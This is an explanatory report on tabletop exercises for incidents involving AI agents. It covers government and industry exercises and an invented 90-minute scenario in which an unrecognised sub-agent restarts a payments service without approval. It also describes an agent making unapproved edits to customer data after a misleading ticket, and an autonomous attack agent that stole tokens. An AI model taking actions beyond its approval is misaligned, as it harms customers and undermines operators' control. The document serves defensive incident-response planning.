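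The second exercise took place later in 2024 at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing for AI models. Scale reported that more than 90 experts took part, including some from the financial sector. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* page, this group tested a draft playbook with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their systems. The page describes a scenario only for the first exercise.

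CISA published the finished *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. It describes how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and what CISA may do with that information. Jen Easterly, CISA's director at the time, said about 150 specialists had shaped the playbook through the two exercises.

The stated aims and reported lessons of these exercises do not cover one agent passing authority to another. They treat the AI system as a target of attack and concentrate on which organisations should talk to each other. Both exercises took place before Google released A2A. Official guidance on agents came later still. In a newsletter, TinyFish describes a document that CISA, the National Security Agency and their counterparts in four other countries issued on 1 May 2026 as the first joint government security guidance written specifically for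 agents. The playbook could still help the shop decide what to report to the government about an incident, but not how to find or stop the agents involved.

### Exercises with agents in 2025 and 2026

Later exercises have included AI agents, mostly as attackers or defenders. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior US security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue agents. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue agent. The shop would face a smaller version of this problem, because an engineer's stolen login, a hijacked specialist and an honest mistake each call for a different first step.

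RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila ran three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Each had 15 to 20 participants and a scenario in which criminals exploited a fictional AI model. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports that without agreed thresholds for a crisis, officials spent their time debating what they were facing instead of responding. The shop could avoid this by agreeing on a trigger in advance. For example, it could decide to stop all agents on a task if one of them takes an irreversible action that nobody on duty can explain.

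Military exercises have looked at agents as tools. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes a half-day event in April with 14 executives, meant to speed up the adoption of agents for cyber defence. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that the executives discussed how agents could help fend off continuous attacks during a hypothetical crisis in the Indo-Pacific. Kovacs's *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (2026) reports that NATO's cyber defence centre has since brought agents into its training for offensive operations.

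*The Credential That Should Have Expired* (2026), a 90-minute script from the consultancy Synergetic Solutions, is the closest match to the shop's problem. An invented company, Ferncliff Bookings, has an AI agent that handles support tickets for hotels. One morning, staff learn that the agent made 214 changes across 19 customers' data overnight, all tagged with one ticket that asked for changes to "the other properties in my group". The team first suspects that the ticket misled the agent, then that a model update changed its behaviour. At minute 60, the server's access log shows that somebody at an outside address used the agent's credential to export guest records almost 90 minutes before the ticket existed.

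The agent's log supports one explanation and the server's log adds another, so a team that checks only the agent's log may give customers the wrong explanation. The team must also choose whether to revoke two credentials immediately or first save evidence about who created the second one. The script involves only one agent, but a companion script, Synergetic Solutions' *The Edits Nobody Approved* (2026), adds many outside agents and an account that nobody remembers approving. The consultancy sells facilitation and has published scripts but no results.

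No tabletop exercise published in 2025 or 2026 appears to trace a person's authority through an orchestrator to its sub-agents. Few companies may be ready to run one. In the opinion piece *Thought for the week*, the lawyer Hengesbaugh (2026) observes that many response plans have been tested in exercises on ransomware and stolen credentials, but not many organisations have updated them for AI incidents.

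### Ninety minutes on the checkout restart

The shop can write its own exercise. In the invented version below, the participants are the on-call engineer, the developer of the orchestrator, the owner of the payments platform, the security lead, the customer support manager, and a director with the authority to accept lost sales. The facilitator and the note-taker make no decisions. Synergetic Solutions' ground rules also work well here: nobody grades individuals, and people answer with the staff, tools and plans they have today.

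The day before the exercise, the facilitator runs a harmless task on an isolated copy of the shop's systems, using an orchestrator that starts a known set of agents. Staff can then look up that task in real logs during the exercise. This goes a little beyond NIST's definition of a tabletop, but without real logs the group could only guess how long a search would take.

The first ten minutes are for the briefing and the last 15 for the list of changes. In between, the facilitator reads out five facts:

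| Minute | New fact | What the group must decide |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Payments restarted at 20:04 and cut off four hundred customers. Nobody in the room ordered it. | Whether to stop every agent, and who may accept the lost sales if checkout gets slower |
| 22 | The platform's log names only the on-call engineer, who did not type the command. | Whether to suspend the engineer's account, and who authorised the work |
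| 36 | The agent software's log shows that a sub-agent named memory-helper sent the request. Nobody recognises it. | Which agents belong to this task, who started each one, and which are still running |
| 50 | The engineer clicked Approve at 20:01, but for a higher memory limit. | Whether anyone agreed to the restart |
| 62 | Memory-helper also gave work to an agent at the payment provider. The provider's night desk refuses to cut that agent's access. | What the shop can block by itself, whom to call, and whom to tell |

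Suspending the engineer's account in response to the second fact would stop agents that use the engineer's login, but it would also lock out the person who knows most about the task. Agents with their own tokens might keep running. The group also has to separate who started the job from who agreed to the restart, because the log doesn't distinguish them. The engineer started the job with the instruction to fix checkout if that was safe, but this doesn't establish who agreed to the restart.

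When the unknown sub-agent appears, somebody will probably want to shut it down at once. That could erase its working notes, which may be the only record of why it acted. Leaving it alone could allow another restart. A good answer is to have the payments platform block all restarts for now and copy the logs before stopping the agent. The exercise is a chance to find out, before a real incident, whether anyone in the room knows how to do that and has permission to.

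For the fourth fact, the group compares the approval with the action, field by field:

| Field | Approval record | Platform and agent logs | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Raise memory limit | Restart | No |
| Target | Payments service | Payments service | Yes |
| Agent | Specialist | Memory-helper | No |
| Time | 20:01 | 20:04 | Plausible |

A group in a hurry may conclude that the engineer approved the restart because the target and time fit. The platform owner might make the better argument that, on some platforms, raising a memory limit restarts the service automatically. The group can settle this by checking the logs for a separate restart request from memory-helper. If there isn't one, the agent did what the engineer approved, and the shop needs to fix the approval prompt because the side effect was missing from it.

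The provider's refusal may be sensible, since an attacker could also phone the night desk and demand that it cut off an agent. If the contract lets only two named people at the shop make this request, and one has left the company, the group should discover that during the exercise. Meanwhile, the shop can block the provider's agent at its own payments platform, but it can't stop what the agent does inside the provider's systems or take back customer data the agent already has. The support manager also needs to know what to tell the four hundred customers, some of whom may have paid before the restart and would pay twice if they tried again.

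### What to measure

A lively discussion can leave everyone feeling prepared, so the facilitator should also record results that the shop can compare from one exercise to the next:

| Measure | When the clock stops | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to name the authorising person | The group shows who started the task and who, if anyone, approved the restart | The name in the platform's log by itself |
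| Minutes to list every descendant agent | The list matches the facilitator's | A partial list |
| Minutes to revoke all their credentials | The isolated platform has refused a request from every agent that should lose access | A screen that reports "revoked" |
| Whether the approval matches the action | No clock: the group compares the fields | "The engineer clicked Approve" |

The clock for the authorising person starts with the second fact, and the clock for the descendant agents starts with the third. The revocation clock starts when somebody gives the order. The security lead carries out the revocation on the isolated copy while the others deal with the provider.

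Suppose the facilitator's task started seven agents under the orchestrator. After 24 minutes, the group lists six agents, one of which belongs to an old task.

```
Agents on the group's list:       6
Agents that belong to this task:  5 of 7 = 71%
Agents missed:                    2
Time to a complete list:          not reached
```

Recording 24 minutes as the result would be wrong. The two missing agents may still have working credentials, and a team won't revoke the credentials of agents it doesn't know about. The revocation measure therefore fails too, however quickly the security lead revokes the other five agents' credentials.

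SANS, a security training organisation, recommends timing similar tasks. One is to pick a service account at random and find out what it has done in the last 90 days and what it can reach. Another is to replace every credential, human and non-human, "for real rather than on paper". SANS drew these tasks from a July 2026 incident in which an autonomous agent issued about 20,000 commands against a company and stole service account tokens. The company's alerts fired, but at the wrong severity and over a weekend, so nobody on call received a page. SANS sells courses on these skills, but the tasks are useful without them.

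The missed alerts also point to a weakness in the shop's exercise. If everyone is already in a meeting room on a Tuesday morning, the exercise doesn't measure how long it takes to reach them. The shop could begin with a real call to the on-call phone on a Saturday night and record when somebody answers.

### Turning "we think revocation works" into a test

The platform owner is likely to say, "If we withdraw the orchestrator's access, we think everything under it stops." The note-taker should record this as an untested assumption. To test it, the group has to specify what triggers the withdrawal, which agents it affects, how quickly it takes effect, and what counts as stopping. A testable version might be "Within ten seconds of withdrawing the orchestrator's authority, the payments platform rejects every request that depends on it."

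The tester should withdraw the authority mid-task, because Reid and colleagues stress that a permission change has to interrupt agents already working. The tester also needs to write down the expected result for each agent. If the specialist also works on refunds, an instruction to revoke all descendants would be wrong under the rule for shared agents that Zhou and Zhang describe.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running many agents, gives a useful list of what to record: the time of the withdrawal, the delay before it took effect, the actions agents completed during that delay, and any remaining exposure. The software should also report agents it could not reach, and call in people if the withdrawal takes longer than a preset limit.

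In the shop's test, each agent sends the isolated payments platform a harmless request every second, and one restart waits in a queue. The tester withdraws the orchestrator's authority at 20:10:00. The results might look like this:

| Agent or job | What happened | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, checkout task | Last accepted request at 20:10:03 | 3 seconds | Pass |
| Memory-helper | Last accepted request at 20:10:08 | 8 seconds | Pass |
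| Queued restart | Ran at 20:14:30 | 270 seconds | Fail |
| Provider's agent | No report | Unknown | Unresolved |
| Specialist, refund task | Continued normally | None | Pass |

The average delay is irrelevant here because one late restart is enough to interrupt customers. The shop now knows that its revocation can take at least four and a half minutes. This is the revoked-parent test from the red-team plan, which now has an owner and a reason because of the exercise. A specific entry in the list of changes is easier to check than "improve revocation". For example, it could give the platform owner until 15 January to make queued restarts check for withdrawn authority, and count the work as done only when a repeat test shows that none run after the ten-second limit.

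### Whether exercises improve the response

There is little evidence that tabletop exercises improve how people handle real incidents. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) surveys the academic literature and finds that most of the exercises described there don't systematically collect data on what participants learn. Most also follow a fixed sequence, so participants' choices don't change what happens next. The shop's exercise has the same weakness, since the provider refuses to help at minute 62 whatever the group did earlier.

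Newer work on AI-assisted exercises hasn't filled this gap. *AgentBnB* (2025) describes a browser version of a card game about incident response, with language models supporting the players. A small pilot with graduate students showed that the system was feasible, but not that the students would handle a break-in better. The reports from CISA and RAND record what participants discussed and recommended. The companies quoted in CISA's announcements praise the exercises, but they had taken part in them or helped write the playbook, so they were unlikely to be critical.

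A convincing study would randomly assign some teams to do an exercise and others to read the same response plan, then time both groups on a simulated incident some months later. The shop is too small for that, but it could repeat its exercise after six months with new facts and compare the four measures. Some of any improvement would come from knowing the format.

Exercises can reveal gaps in procedure, a more modest benefit that needs no such study to confirm. If nobody in the room knows who may revoke the provider's access, the shop has found a gap it can fix the next day. The CISA exercises helped in this way when officials and companies worked out whom to call.

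Language models can also play the participants. In *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, Hogan and Brennen (2024) used one to play an exercise about an AI incident in less than a minute, while a small group of people might need 20 minutes or more. Repeated runs give different outcomes, so the shop's facilitator could use them to find confusing facts in the script beforehand. But a simulated engineer can't reveal who at the shop has the administrator password, which is much of what the exercise is meant to find out.

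Exercises with real staff have limits too. The scenario's author invents the facts and tends to choose failures that somebody has already thought of. The facilitator delivers those facts on schedule. At minute 36 of the shop exercise, staff receive the log containing memory-helper's name, whereas in a real incident they might not think to open it. The exercise also can't show how often such an incident would happen.

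Participants usually cooperate, and a colleague plays the provider's night desk. The real desk might be more helpful, or might not answer at all. A real attacker would react when the shop began cutting off access, and an agent could restart payments a second time while the group was still discussing the first.

The most serious limit of a tabletop exercise is that it doesn't test the software. If all the participants wrongly believe that a token expires after ten minutes, the discussion will go smoothly and they will record a success. Synergetic Solutions built its script around a mistake of this kind. Ferncliff's policy required service credentials to expire every 90 days, but nobody had added the agent's credential to the list, and it still worked after eight months.
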